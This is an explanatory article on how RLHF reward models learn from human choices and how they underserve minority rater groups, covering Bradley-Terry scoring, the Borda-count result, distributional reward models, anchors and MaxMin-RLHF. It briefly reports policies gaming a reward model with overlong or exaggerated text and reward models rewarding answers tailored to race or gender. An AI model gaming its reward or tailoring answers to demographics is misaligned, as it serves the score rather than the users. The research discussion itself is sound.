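# Probing and repairing reward models across diverse human preferences

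## How a reward model learns from human choices

A reward model is a neural network that assigns a single score to an answer to a prompt. Developers train it on people's choices between answers to give higher scores to the answers people prefer, then use those scores to train a language model. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became the usual way to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that does what its users ask.

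People do not all make the same choices, though. A reward model can predict one group's choices well and another's badly, and the language model learns from the bad predictions as well as the good ones. Since 2023, researchers have tried to measure and explain these gaps, and several have proposed repairs.

### From choices to scores

OpenAI published an early and very influential example of the procedure. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company made InstructGPT from its language model GPT-3. Before any comparisons began, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce passable answers, using about 13,000 prompts paired with good answers, mostly written by hired workers.

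The first stage proper is collecting choices. A rater, meaning a person whose choices between answers serve as training or test data, saw a prompt with four to nine answers and ranked them. The researchers then split each ranking into preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a record of which one the rater chose. Four answers give up to 6 pairs and nine give up to 36, so some 33,000 prompts yielded roughly ten times as many pairs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that developers ask for comparisons because qualities like tone or politeness have no one correct answer to write down, and people find it much easier to pick the better of two.

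In the second stage, developers fit the reward model. They take an existing language model, known as the base model, and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 as the base model, even when training its 175-billion-parameter assistant, because larger reward models were less stable to train.

No rater ever gives a score, so something has to connect scores to choices. The usual connection is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It is the assumption that the chance of choosing answer A over answer B is the logistic function σ of the difference between their scores:

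$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $r(x,A)$ is the score of A. Equal scores give an even chance. If the rater chose answer $y_w$ and passed over answer $y_l$, the loss for that pair, which is the quantity training tries to make small, is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose someone asks for advice about a quarrel with a parent. Answer A urges a frank talk and answer B urges patience, and the reward model currently scores them 1.5 and 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, if the rater picks A, and −ln 0.27, about 1.31, if the rater picks B. Training pushes the two scores apart after a choice of A and towards each other after a choice of B. The strength of the push equals the predicted probability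 of the other choice, which is 0.27 after a choice of A and 0.73 after a choice of B. If 73 out of 100 raters pick A, the pushes cancel (73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73) and the scores stay where they are.

A score difference of 1 accurately reflects a 73–27 split among raters, but it doesn't show who was in the minority. The 27 may have been scattered at random among the raters, or they may all have come from one country where people think frankness towards a parent is rude. Liu and colleagues note that the standard formula assumes all raters share the same underlying preferences, and that the estimated scores can be biased when they don't.

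The loss also depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. Because both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, the training data don't determine how a score under one prompt compares with a score under another. This matters when researchers compare average scores between groups.

### From scores to a trained language model

In the third stage, developers train a language model, called the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI ran 256,000 such rounds on about 31,000 prompts, and no person chose between answers during this stage.

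A policy that does nothing except chase the score will find answers that score well and read badly. Liu and colleagues mention repetitive, overlong and stylistically exaggerated text. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler, which grows as the policy's probabilities for answers move away from those of a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage. The policy then maximises

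$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, and $\beta$ sets its price. OpenAI used $\beta = 0.02$, which is cheap: an answer that the policy has made ten times as likely as before costs 0.02 × ln 10, or about 0.05 points of score.

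The exact solution to the formula is a policy that multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the quarrel with the parent, the frank answer leads by 1 point, so its odds against the patient answer grow by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. Even a lead of 0.1 would multiply the odds by about 150. Real training stops well short of the exact solution, but it moves in that direction. So even if the reward model accurately records a 73–27 split, the policy will tend to give nearly everyone the frank answer, including the minority who prefer the patient one.

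Some developers skip the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to the preference pairs. The best-known method of this kind, direct preference optimisation, is derived from the same formula and Bradley-Terry assumption, so it has the same difficulty.

### Whose choices went into InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues looked for people who agreed with the researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking answers, and who could write tactful replies to delicate prompts. They used a soft cut-off of 75% agreement for flagging and ranking. Because the company could not legally hire by demographic group, it also asked candidates for which cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. This screening probably produced careful raters, but it also favoured people who judged as OpenAI's staff did.

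Nineteen of the contractors answered an anonymous survey. About 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, though in a sample this small 22% is only four people. Roughly three quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or over, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. No respondent identified as Middle Eastern or Indigenous. More than 96% of the prompts were in English.

The raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI paid only one person to judge most comparisons, so the data seldom showed where people disagreed. To test whether the reward model could predict raters it had not learned from, the researchers divided the raters into five sets, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for raters in the training sets and 69.6% for those left out. The drop is small, but all the raters came through the same hiring process, so we can't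 infer much about other people from it.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledged that their raters were "clearly not representative of the full spectrum of people" whom the models would affect, and that they had fitted InstructGPT to the preferences of a specific group, mostly the raters and themselves. They thought it impossible to train one system that follows everybody's preferences, and suggested models that developers could condition on the preferences of a chosen group. In its public announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI added that following the average rater may be wrong, and argued that when a text disproportionately affects a minority, that minority's preferences should count for more.

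### What it means to underweight a group

People who complain that a reward model underweights a group often mean that it predicts that group's choices less accurately than other groups' choices. The agreement rate measures this accuracy as the share of a group's preference pairs that the reward model orders as the group's members did. The agreement disparity is the difference between the highest and lowest agreement rates among the groups compared. If the reward model orders 70% of one group's pairs correctly, 66% of another's and 62% of a third's, the disparity is 8 percentage points. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) defines fairness in nearly the same way, as an equal probability of ranking a pair correctly for every group.

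With 200 pairs per group, the standard error of the difference between groups is almost 5 points, so chance could well account for much of an 8-point disparity. With 1,000 pairs per group, the standard error is about 2 points. A disparity can also arise because the members of one group agree with each other more than the members of another. If one group splits 70–30 on every pair and another splits 62–38, with the same favourite each time, a reward model that always ranks the favourite first will match 70% of the first group's choices and 62% of the second's. The disparity is 8 points, even though no single ranking could have matched either group's choices more often.

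Another complaint is that reward models give lower scores to a group's language or views, or to answers when the prompt mentions the group. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) compared average scores across eight demographic groups. In every reward model it covered, the averages differed significantly for at least 23 of the 28 pairs of groups. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) kept the answer fixed and changed only the demographic attribute in the prompt. The same answer systematically scored higher when the prompt named a white or male person.

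The training algorithm determines whether such a bonus affects the policy. GRPO, a common algorithm, rates each answer against other answers to the same prompt, so a bonus they all share cancels out. But the experiment also found that answers scored higher with the version of the prompt the policy had written them for, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. This bonus does not cancel out, so training on those scores rewards the policy for tailoring its answers to a person's race or gender.

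Finally, a group may have had less influence on training. If its members supplied 5% of the preference pairs, they account for 5% of the average loss, even if they make up a third of the users. A group that supplied no pairs can still have a high agreement rate if its tastes happen to match the raters'. The rate can also be low for a group that supplied half the pairs, if its members often disagree with one another.

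Researchers suspect three causes behind the gaps. The first is sampling skew, where the mix of raters differs from the mix of people the model serves. Outsiders can check for this only if a dataset records who its raters are, as PRISM does. The second is pooled training, which fits one reward model to all raters' choices without identifying who made each one. According to a 2023 proof, this amounts to ranking answers by a kind of vote. The third is the base model, which may have leanings from its original training text even before it is trained on raters' choices.

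### Human choices in the training of 2026

Developers now use other sources of reward alongside reward models trained on human choices. In AI feedback, a language model replaces the human rater and chooses between two answers. Constitutional AI, an influential version, also has a model criticise and revise its own answers using written principles. Developers often still train a reward model on the AI's choices, which passes on any bias in the AI judge. For mathematics and code, developers can replace learned preferences with a program that checks whether the answer is right.

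The laboratories' own documents mention both human preferences and other sources of feedback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, gives the values in the company's written constitution as the aim of post-training, and also mentions workers the company engages for "preference selection". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data for reinforcement learning alongside synthetic data and some user chats, without separating people's preferences from those of models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* includes human-preference data among the post-training material, and its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the earlier card. OpenAI credits part of the better alignment of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to "our grading during reinforcement learning", which could mean a reward model,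 an AI judge or an automatic check. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much weight human choices still carry in any of these systems. Liu and colleagues regard automatic checks as a complement to human feedback, since no program can verify tone or helpfulness. Nor can a program verify the advice about the parent, or the answers to most questions on which groups of people are likely to disagree.

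## The 2023 proof that pooled training ranks answers by votes

When raters disagree about advice of this kind, pooled training still has to give each answer a single score. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that, under ideal conditions, these scores rank answers in the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. They also proposed a reward model that gives each answer a spread of scores, so that developers can see where raters differ.

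### Hidden context and the Pell Grant

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean any information that affects raters' choices but doesn't reach the reward model. The rater's identity is the obvious example, but the day of the week, the instructions a rater was following or a lapse of attention could also count. They write a rater's utility for an answer $a$, or how much the rater values it, as $u(a,z)$, where $z$ is the hidden context. The reward model receives only $a$ and learns from $p(a,b)$, the share of choices between $a$ and $b$ in which raters picked $a$, across all values of $z$.

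The paper's main example is a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they like answers that mention the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read about something else, so pooled training teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out. This helps most students a little but greatly harms those who need the money.

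Some invented utilities make the problem concrete. Let 80% of raters have high incomes and prefer the answer without aid information by 0.1. The other 20% prefer the answer with it by 1.0. If everyone picks their favourite, the answer without aid information wins 80% of the choices. The Bradley-Terry model fits that split when the score gap $d$ satisfies $\sigma(d) = 0.8$, which gives

$$d = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

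in favour of leaving the grant out. Average utility favours the other answer, because mentioning the grant costs 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and gains 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.20, a net benefit of 0.12. If the low-income students cared a hundred times as much, the score gap would still be ln 4.

This result depends on raters always choosing the answer they prefer. If each rater instead chose with Bradley-Terry probabilities based on their own utilities, the high-income raters would pick the answer without aid information only 52.5% of the time, and the low-income raters 26.9% of the time. That answer's overall share would be 47.4%, so the answer that mentions the grant would get the higher score. People with weak preferences choose less consistently, so the reward model can get some information about preference strength from their choices. This information diminishes as preferences get stronger. If all the utilities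 were multiplied by ten, the answer without aid information would win again, with 58.5%.

### The theorem and its proof

In a Borda election, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every rival that the voter ranks lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues use an equivalent definition based on shares of choices:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

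Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is their number. The Borda count of an answer is the average share of raters who choose it over another answer, with its comparison against itself counted as a half. Theorem 3.1 states that if $\hat{u}$ is the score that pooled training learns, then

$$\hat{u}(a) > \hat{u}(b) \iff \mathrm{BC}(a) > \mathrm{BC}(b)$$

The theorem assumes unlimited data, so collecting more choices from the same customers wouldn't solve the Pell Grant problem. It also assumes that developers draw pairs uniformly at random, and that the reward model can give each answer any score, regardless of the other answers' scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues also allow for a penalty on large scores, because if every rater preferred one answer to another, the best-fitting gap between their scores could be infinite.

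The proof starts from the pushes that training gives to scores. With more than two answers, the score of $a$ stops moving when the pushes from all the pairs that contain it cancel. Leaving out the penalty, this means

$$\sum_{c \neq a}\big[\sigma(\hat{u}(a) - \hat{u}(c)) - p(a,c)\big] = 0$$

The first term is the predicted chance that $a$ beats $c$, and the second is how often it actually does. The predictions for individual pairs can be wrong, but the errors for each answer must add up to zero. So every answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate.

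Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, complete the argument using a function $f(t)$, the average predicted win rate of an imaginary answer with score $t$ against all the answers. Raising $t$ raises every predicted win rate, so $f$ always increases. The Borda count of each real answer equals $f$ of its score, so one answer has a higher count than another exactly when it has a higher score. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that the penalty adds a multiple of the score to this equation. That multiple also increases with the score, so the ranking stays the same.

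The mathematics is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace the balance of predicted and real win rates to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results, and find nearly the same theorem in a 2009 paper on voting. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied this mathematics to human feedback with hidden context. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that, with enough data, direct preference optimisation also orders answers by the same kind of count.

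### How a third answer changes the winner

The Borda count is the same as majority rule when there are only two answers, but the two can differ when there are three. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If developers compare only A and B, A wins by 60 to 40. If they add C, every 100 raters give A 120 points, B 140 and C 40, so B wins even though a majority prefers A to both B and C.

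Solving the balance equations for this case gives scores of about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The reward model then makes these predictions:

| Pair | Raters who choose the first answer | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are off by about 18 points, and the errors cancel for each answer. A single score per answer cannot fit all three splits, so training spreads the error across them and gets the winner of the first pair wrong.

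The learned order of B, A, C benefits the 40% minority. It matches each camp's preferences on two of the three pairs, so both have an agreement rate of 67% and the agreement disparity is zero. Following the majority on every pair would give A, B, C, which would raise the majority's agreement rate to 100% and lower the minority's to 33%. In the Pell Grant example, which had only two answers, the rates were 100% and 0%.

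How well a minority does therefore depends on whether the majority ranks the minority's favourite answer second or near the bottom. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers over ones that a narrow majority loves, and mention the standard complaint that it rewards blandness.

Many developers collect several choices for each pair but train only on the majority's choice, which removes the minority's protection. As Halpern and colleagues point out, training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks each answer by how many others it beats in a majority vote. A beats two answers, B beats one and C beats none, so A comes first.

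### Why the choice of pairs matters

When developers don't draw pairs uniformly, the relevant Borda count is weighted, so each comparison counts in proportion to how often the rival answer appears. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) defines this count while bounding how much average utility pooled training can lose. In the example, B beats A only if C, which nobody wants to win, makes up more than a fifth of the answers that developers sample.

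A language model usually writes those answers, and if it often produces slightly different versions of C, B gains in the vote even though no rater has changed their mind. Procaccia and colleagues proved that standard training is sensitive to near-duplicates in this way, and confirmed it in a small experiment with language models as raters. Their remedy gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. Developers then have to decide when two answers count as close, which requires a judgement about what matters in an answer.

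The theorem also assumes that each answer's score can be set independently. Real reward models violate this assumption because a neural network uses the same parameters to score all answers, so raising one score can change many others. Halpern and colleagues survey proofs that, under this restriction, training can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the lower-ranked one. The theorem is therefore best read as describing a rule that pooled training approximates, and it doesn't guarantee the order of any particular pair.

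### What pairs cannot reveal about average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooled training does order answers by average utility when raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. That assumption might fit careless mistakes, but it is a poor fit for the Pell Grant case, where raters have a reason to differ sharply over one topic.

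No algorithm that learns only from pairwise comparisons can always rank answers by average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two imaginary populations in which everyone gives answer A a utility of 0. In the first, half the raters give answer B a utility of 3 and half give it −1, for an average of 1. In the second, half give it 1 and half give it −3, for an average of −1. Both populations split 50–50 between A and B, so any algorithm must produce the same scores for both populations, and the order will be wrong for at least one.

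Procaccia and colleagues found that the problem remains when raters choose with Bradley-Terry noise. Even with two types of rater and two answers, the learned scores can be arbitrarily far from the average utilities. Asking each rater more than one question helps. According to Halpern and colleagues, a single comparison per rater cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one split into two strongly opposed halves. Two comparisons per rater are enough to tell them apart under fairly mild conditions, because they show which choices the same rater tends to make together.

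Developers should not necessarily aim for average utility. The Borda count gives little weight to extreme preferences, which is bad for the low-income students. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever feels most strongly "could be quite dangerous".

### Why raters gain by misreporting

A voting rule gives voters reasons to lie. In the three-answer example, A loses to B by 120 points to 140. Each of A's 60 supporters can take one point from B by falsely choosing C over B, without lying about A. If 21 of them do this, B drops to 119 and A wins.

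In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied how much damage such lies can do to a published method that learns a separate reward function for each rater and maximises the average. In the worst case, one rater who disagrees with everyone else can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature of the answers that nobody cares about. Raters can also manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, which aims to help the worst-off group.

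Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that if a method never gives any of its $k$ raters a reason to lie, its average utility can be as low as $1/k$ of the best possible. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. Under further assumptions, they show that taking the median of the raters' learned preferences nearly removes the incentive to lie, with a smaller loss of utility.

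All this assumes that raters know how to exploit the rule. A paid worker who sees random pairs and doesn't know what the other workers chose would struggle to work out which lie would help. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) accepts that such ignorance may weaken the incentive to lie, but argues that developers often can't rely on raters being ignorant. An organised group that submits many coordinated choices through a public feedback button would be a more plausible threat.

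### Giving each answer a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues address hidden context with distributional preference learning, which replaces the usual reward model with a distributional reward model that outputs a spread of possible scores for each answer. The spread is meant to cover the different utilities that raters assign to the answer. It doesn't represent a shortage of data, so it need not shrink as the data grow.

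The mean-and-variance version has two outputs for each answer, a mean $\hat\mu$ and a standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, which together define a bell curve. When a rater chooses $a$ over $b$, let $m$ be the mean of $a$ minus the mean of $b$, and let $v$ be the sum of the squares of their standard deviations. The loss is

$$-\log \Phi\big(m / \sqrt{v}\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that a random draw from the first curve exceeds a random draw from the second. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the chance is 92%. If both standard deviations are 2, it falls to 64%. An ordinary reward model can express disagreement only by moving two scores together, but this one can also widen the curves. Comparisons with other answers help it choose between the two. An answer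 that sometimes beats excellent rivals and sometimes loses to terrible ones needs a wide curve.

The categorical version replaces the bell curve with a probability for each of a fixed set of evenly spaced scores, ten in the experiments. The loss is again minus the logarithm of the chance that a draw for the chosen answer beats a draw for the other, with ties counted as a half. An answer's distribution can now have two separate peaks. For example, the model could place the Pell Grant answer just below its rival with probability 80% and far above it with probability 20%. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), which develops a related probabilistic reward model, shows that the Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which the difference between two scores follows a standard logistic distribution.

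To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapt the explained-variance measure $r^2$ from regression:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\hat\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\hat\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma(a)^2]}$$

The numerator is the variance of the mean scores across answers. The second term in the denominator is the average variance of the scores for a single answer. If the numerator is 3 and the second term is 1, then $r^2$ is 0.75, and under the reward model, hidden context accounts for a quarter of the variation.

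### The test on helpfulness and harmlessness

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data, where it gave wide spreads to the answers that divided the simulated raters. They then tried it on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters chose the more helpful answer for one part and the less harmful answer for the other. If developers mix the parts without labeling them, the standard each rater applied becomes hidden context.

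At first, the reward models could infer which standard to apply from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. A prompt could also reveal a group's preferences, for instance if a student mentions that money is tight. To remove the clue, the researchers had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 applied the same standard as the original rater, the two agreed on 63% of pairs.

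With the clue gone, $r^2$ fell on the mixed data in both versions:

| Training data | Mean-and-variance $r^2$ | Categorical $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The method should produce this drop. The levels are harder to interpret, because on the same helpfulness data the share of variation attributed to hidden context is 11% with one version of the method and 37% with the other. So $r^2$ may be useful for comparing datasets with one version, but it can't establish how much raters disagree in absolute terms. The experiment also mixed two written standards, with a language model supplying half the choices, and groups of people probably differ in messier ways.

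Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that reward models were less likely to favour harmful answers that users had tricked chatbots into giving when each answer was judged by the low end of its spread of scores.

### Using anchors to fix the scale

The trouble with absolute levels is partly mathematical. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) proved that preference pairs alone do not identify a Gaussian reward model, another name for the mean-and-variance version. Many different sets of means and standard deviations would fit even unlimited pairs equally well. As with ordinary scores, adding a constant to every mean changes no prediction. Doubling every mean and standard deviation also changes no prediction, because the loss depends only on their ratio.

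Since raters compare answers only within a prompt, the doubling could apply to only some prompts. A standard deviation of 2 on a question about religion and 1 on a question about cooking therefore doesn't prove that raters disagree more about religion. The measure $r^2$ has the same weakness, because a doubling on only some prompts would change it, although a doubling across the whole dataset would not.

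Fang and colleagues propose adding labels for individual answers, which they call anchors. Each label records whether an answer's utility reaches a fixed threshold, and there are two thresholds, $\tau_1 < \tau_2$, roughly "acceptable" and "good". Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the chances that the answer reaches them, and let $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$. The standard deviation $s$ and the mean $r$ are then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

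Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and an answer has an 84% chance of reaching the lower one and a 31% chance of reaching the upper one. Then $z_1$ is about 1 and $z_2$ is about −0.5, so the only values that fit are a standard deviation of 2/1.5, or about 1.33, and a mean of about 0.33.

Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets with split votes. After training on MultiPref, which has several raters per pair, the plain Gaussian reward model reached 73.2% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The anchored versions reached between 78.4% and 82.1%. The improvement didn't carry over reliably to a second test, PPE-P, where two of the three anchored versions scored 56.3% and 58.2%, below the 59.3% of an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model.

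Existing datasets seldom contain anchor labels, so the researchers derived them from the scores of another reward model or of DeepSeek's language models rather than from human raters. Some of the gain may therefore come from those models' existing ability to judge answers. Each source also produced only one verdict per answer, so the anchors contain no information about how people differ. To make the spread measure human disagreement, developers would need several people to judge each answer against the thresholds, which costs more.

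### What a spread reveals about groups

Even with the right scale, a spread doesn't show which raters are at which end. The categorical version would give the Pell Grant answer the same 80–20 spread if the 20% were low-income students, if they were scattered across all incomes, or if every rater chose that answer one time in five. The loss also treats the scores of two answers as independent draws, although the same rater judged both, so it doesn't capture whether the people who love one answer are the people who hate another.

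With only two answers, the pairs don't show which one has the wide spread of values. Perhaps all raters value the answer without aid information equally and differ over the one that mentions the grant, or perhaps the reverse. Both readings fit an 80–20 split perfectly. If a developer ranks answers by the low end of their spreads, the first reading favours leaving the grant out, because most raters like the answer that mentions it slightly less. The second favours mentioning it, because the low-income students value the answer without it least. The same cautious rule applied to the same data can therefore help or hurt the minority, depending on the reading.

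Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers read the answers with the widest spreads and look for what divides the raters. In the Pell Grant case, a developer might well guess that income divides them, but would need a record of the raters' incomes to check.

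## Limits of a single reward and the first models with several

If a dataset records which choices came from the same person, developers can look for differences between raters by comparing their choices, without knowing anyone's income. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) sorted raters into clusters this way, trained a reward model for each cluster, and then trained a single policy to improve results for whichever cluster it was serving worst. They also proved a lower bound on what a group loses when everybody shares one reward model. Other researchers have since built reward models that adapt to each rater.

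### One score for two opposed groups

Chakraborty and colleagues measure the diversity between two groups of raters by the total variation distance. When raters compare two answers, A and B, to the same prompt, this distance is the difference between the groups' probabilities of picking A. If members of the majority pick A 90% of the time and members of the minority pick it 10%, the distance is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

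Pooled training fits the average of the two probabilities, weighted by how many choices each group supplied. If the majority supplied 80%, the pooled probability of A is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

and the Bradley-Terry model puts A ahead by ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. Recruiting more raters from the minority changes the figures as follows:

| Majority and minority shares | Pooled probability of A | Score lead of A |
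|---|---|---|
| 95–5 | 86% | 1.82 |
| 80–20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 60–40 | 58% | 0.32 |
| 50–50 | 50% | 0 |

A has the higher reward in the first three rows, so the agreement rates stay at 90% for the majority and 10% for the minority. The policy hardly changes either. With the KL coefficient of 0.02 that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a reward difference of 0.32 still multiplies the odds of A by about 10 million in the exact solution.

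At a 50–50 split, the reward model gives A and B equal rewards. Breaking the tie at random would give both groups an agreement rate of 50%, which removes the disparity by making the reward model useless to both. The policy would keep the reference model's odds between A and B, so its preference would depend on the language model's earlier training. A few more minority raters would put B ahead and swap the two groups' agreement rates.

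Balanced recruiting therefore cannot resolve a direct conflict over the same answer. It works better when only one group has a preference. If the majority had no preference and split 50–50, while 90% of the minority's choices favoured B, a minority share of 20% would give B 58% of the pooled choices. Adding minority raters would make the correct ranking easier to learn without making the majority worse off.

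### A lower bound on what a group loses

To generalise the example, Chakraborty and colleagues assume that the score is a weighted sum of features, $r(x,y) = \phi \cdot \psi(x,y)$. Here $\psi(x,y)$ is a vector of features of the prompt and answer, with length at most $D$, and $\phi$ is the vector of weights that training learns. Let $\phi^*$ be the weights that fit unlimited pooled choices, $\phi_u^*$ the weights that fit group $u$ alone, and $\eta(u)$ the group's share of the choices. Lemma 1 states that

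$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}$$

The quantity $\epsilon$ measures how unusual group $u$ is. It is the diversity between $u$ and some reference group $j$, minus the largest diversity between $j$ and any group other than $u$. With only two groups, $\epsilon$ is the diversity between them, which is 0.8 in the example.

The proof first compares probabilities. At an 80–20 mix, the pooled probability of 0.74 is 0.64 above the minority's 0.1, which equals $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$, or 0.8 × 0.8. Moving the weights by a distance $d$ can change a predicted probability by at most $4Dd$, so the pooled and minority weights must be at least 0.64/(4D) apart. The same calculation for the majority gives only 0.16/(4D).

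Theorem 1 extends this to the policy. Its alignment gap, $G_u$, is the amount that group $u$ loses, by its own reward model and after the KL penalty, when it gets the pooled policy instead of one trained for it alone:

$$G_u \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,\lambda_\psi\,(1-\eta(u))}{64\,D^2 L_\pi\,\beta^2}$$

As before, $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. $\lambda_\psi$ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the features, and it is zero if some features are redundant. $L_\pi$ is 1 divided by the smallest probability that the policies give to any answer.

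Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result. Under pooled training, a group with unusual preferences loses at least a certain amount, and this minimum grows as the group's share shrinks. The result doesn't rule out a single policy that everyone finds acceptable, because the loss is measured against a policy made for that group alone. Any compromise will usually fall short of that benchmark, including the one Chakraborty and colleagues propose. The result also applies only when the same prompt and answer get one score for all users. If the prompt reveals the user's group, a single reward model can in principle satisfy both groups.

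The theorem requires $\epsilon$ to be positive, which excludes some important cases. Suppose two minorities each pick A 10% of the time, while the majority picks it 90% of the time. Both are equally far from the majority, so $\epsilon$ is zero and the theorem does not guarantee a loss for either, although pooled training may serve both badly. The proof also assumes that exactly one group's preferences are farthest from the others' and calls that group the "minority", even though it may not be small.

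For a real language model, the bound would be extremely close to zero, because a policy spreads its probability over so many possible texts that the smallest probability is minute and $L_\pi$ is enormous. The proof also has gaps. Its last step uses the bound from Lemma 1 where it needs the square of that bound, which would turn 0.64 into 0.41 in the example and 0.05 into 0.0025 for groups that differ little. An earlier step leaves out the constants that make each policy's probabilities sum to 1. The worked example doesn't depend on any of this, and it supports the main point that pooling pulls the scores away from a group's preferences, more so when the group supplies fewer of the choices.

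### Sorting raters by their choices

Developers often don't know which groups their raters belong to, so Chakraborty and colleagues cluster raters using expectation-maximisation. They choose the number of clusters in advance and start with one reward model for each. In the expectation step, they assign each rater to the reward model that makes the rater's whole set of choices most probable. In the maximisation step, they retrain each reward model on the choices of the raters assigned to it. They repeat both steps until the assignments settle.

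The method needs several choices from each person. In the example, one choice would put a rater in the wrong cluster 10% of the time, even if both reward models were perfect. With three choices on similar pairs, the error rate falls to about 3%, and with five to about 1%.

Anonymous choices don't allow this because, as Halpern and colleagues pointed out, one choice per rater cannot distinguish two opposed camps from an undecided population. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) also distinguishes undecided raters who are torn between the answers from those who have no preference but must choose one. Asking the same rater twice reveals the camps, because two different raters then disagree more often than one rater disagrees with their own earlier choice. Twice the difference between these rates gives the persistent disagreement between people, measured as a variance.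 In an even mix of the example's groups, two different raters disagree 50% of the time, but a rater asked twice changes their choice only 18% of the time. If everyone were torn, both rates would be 50%.

Asking raters the same question again cannot distinguish those who are torn from those who have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues propose letting raters abstain to tell the two apart. Their formula assumes that a rater's two answers are independent given their lasting preference, so a rater who repeats an answer from memory would look more decided than they are. They confirmed the results only on simulated data.

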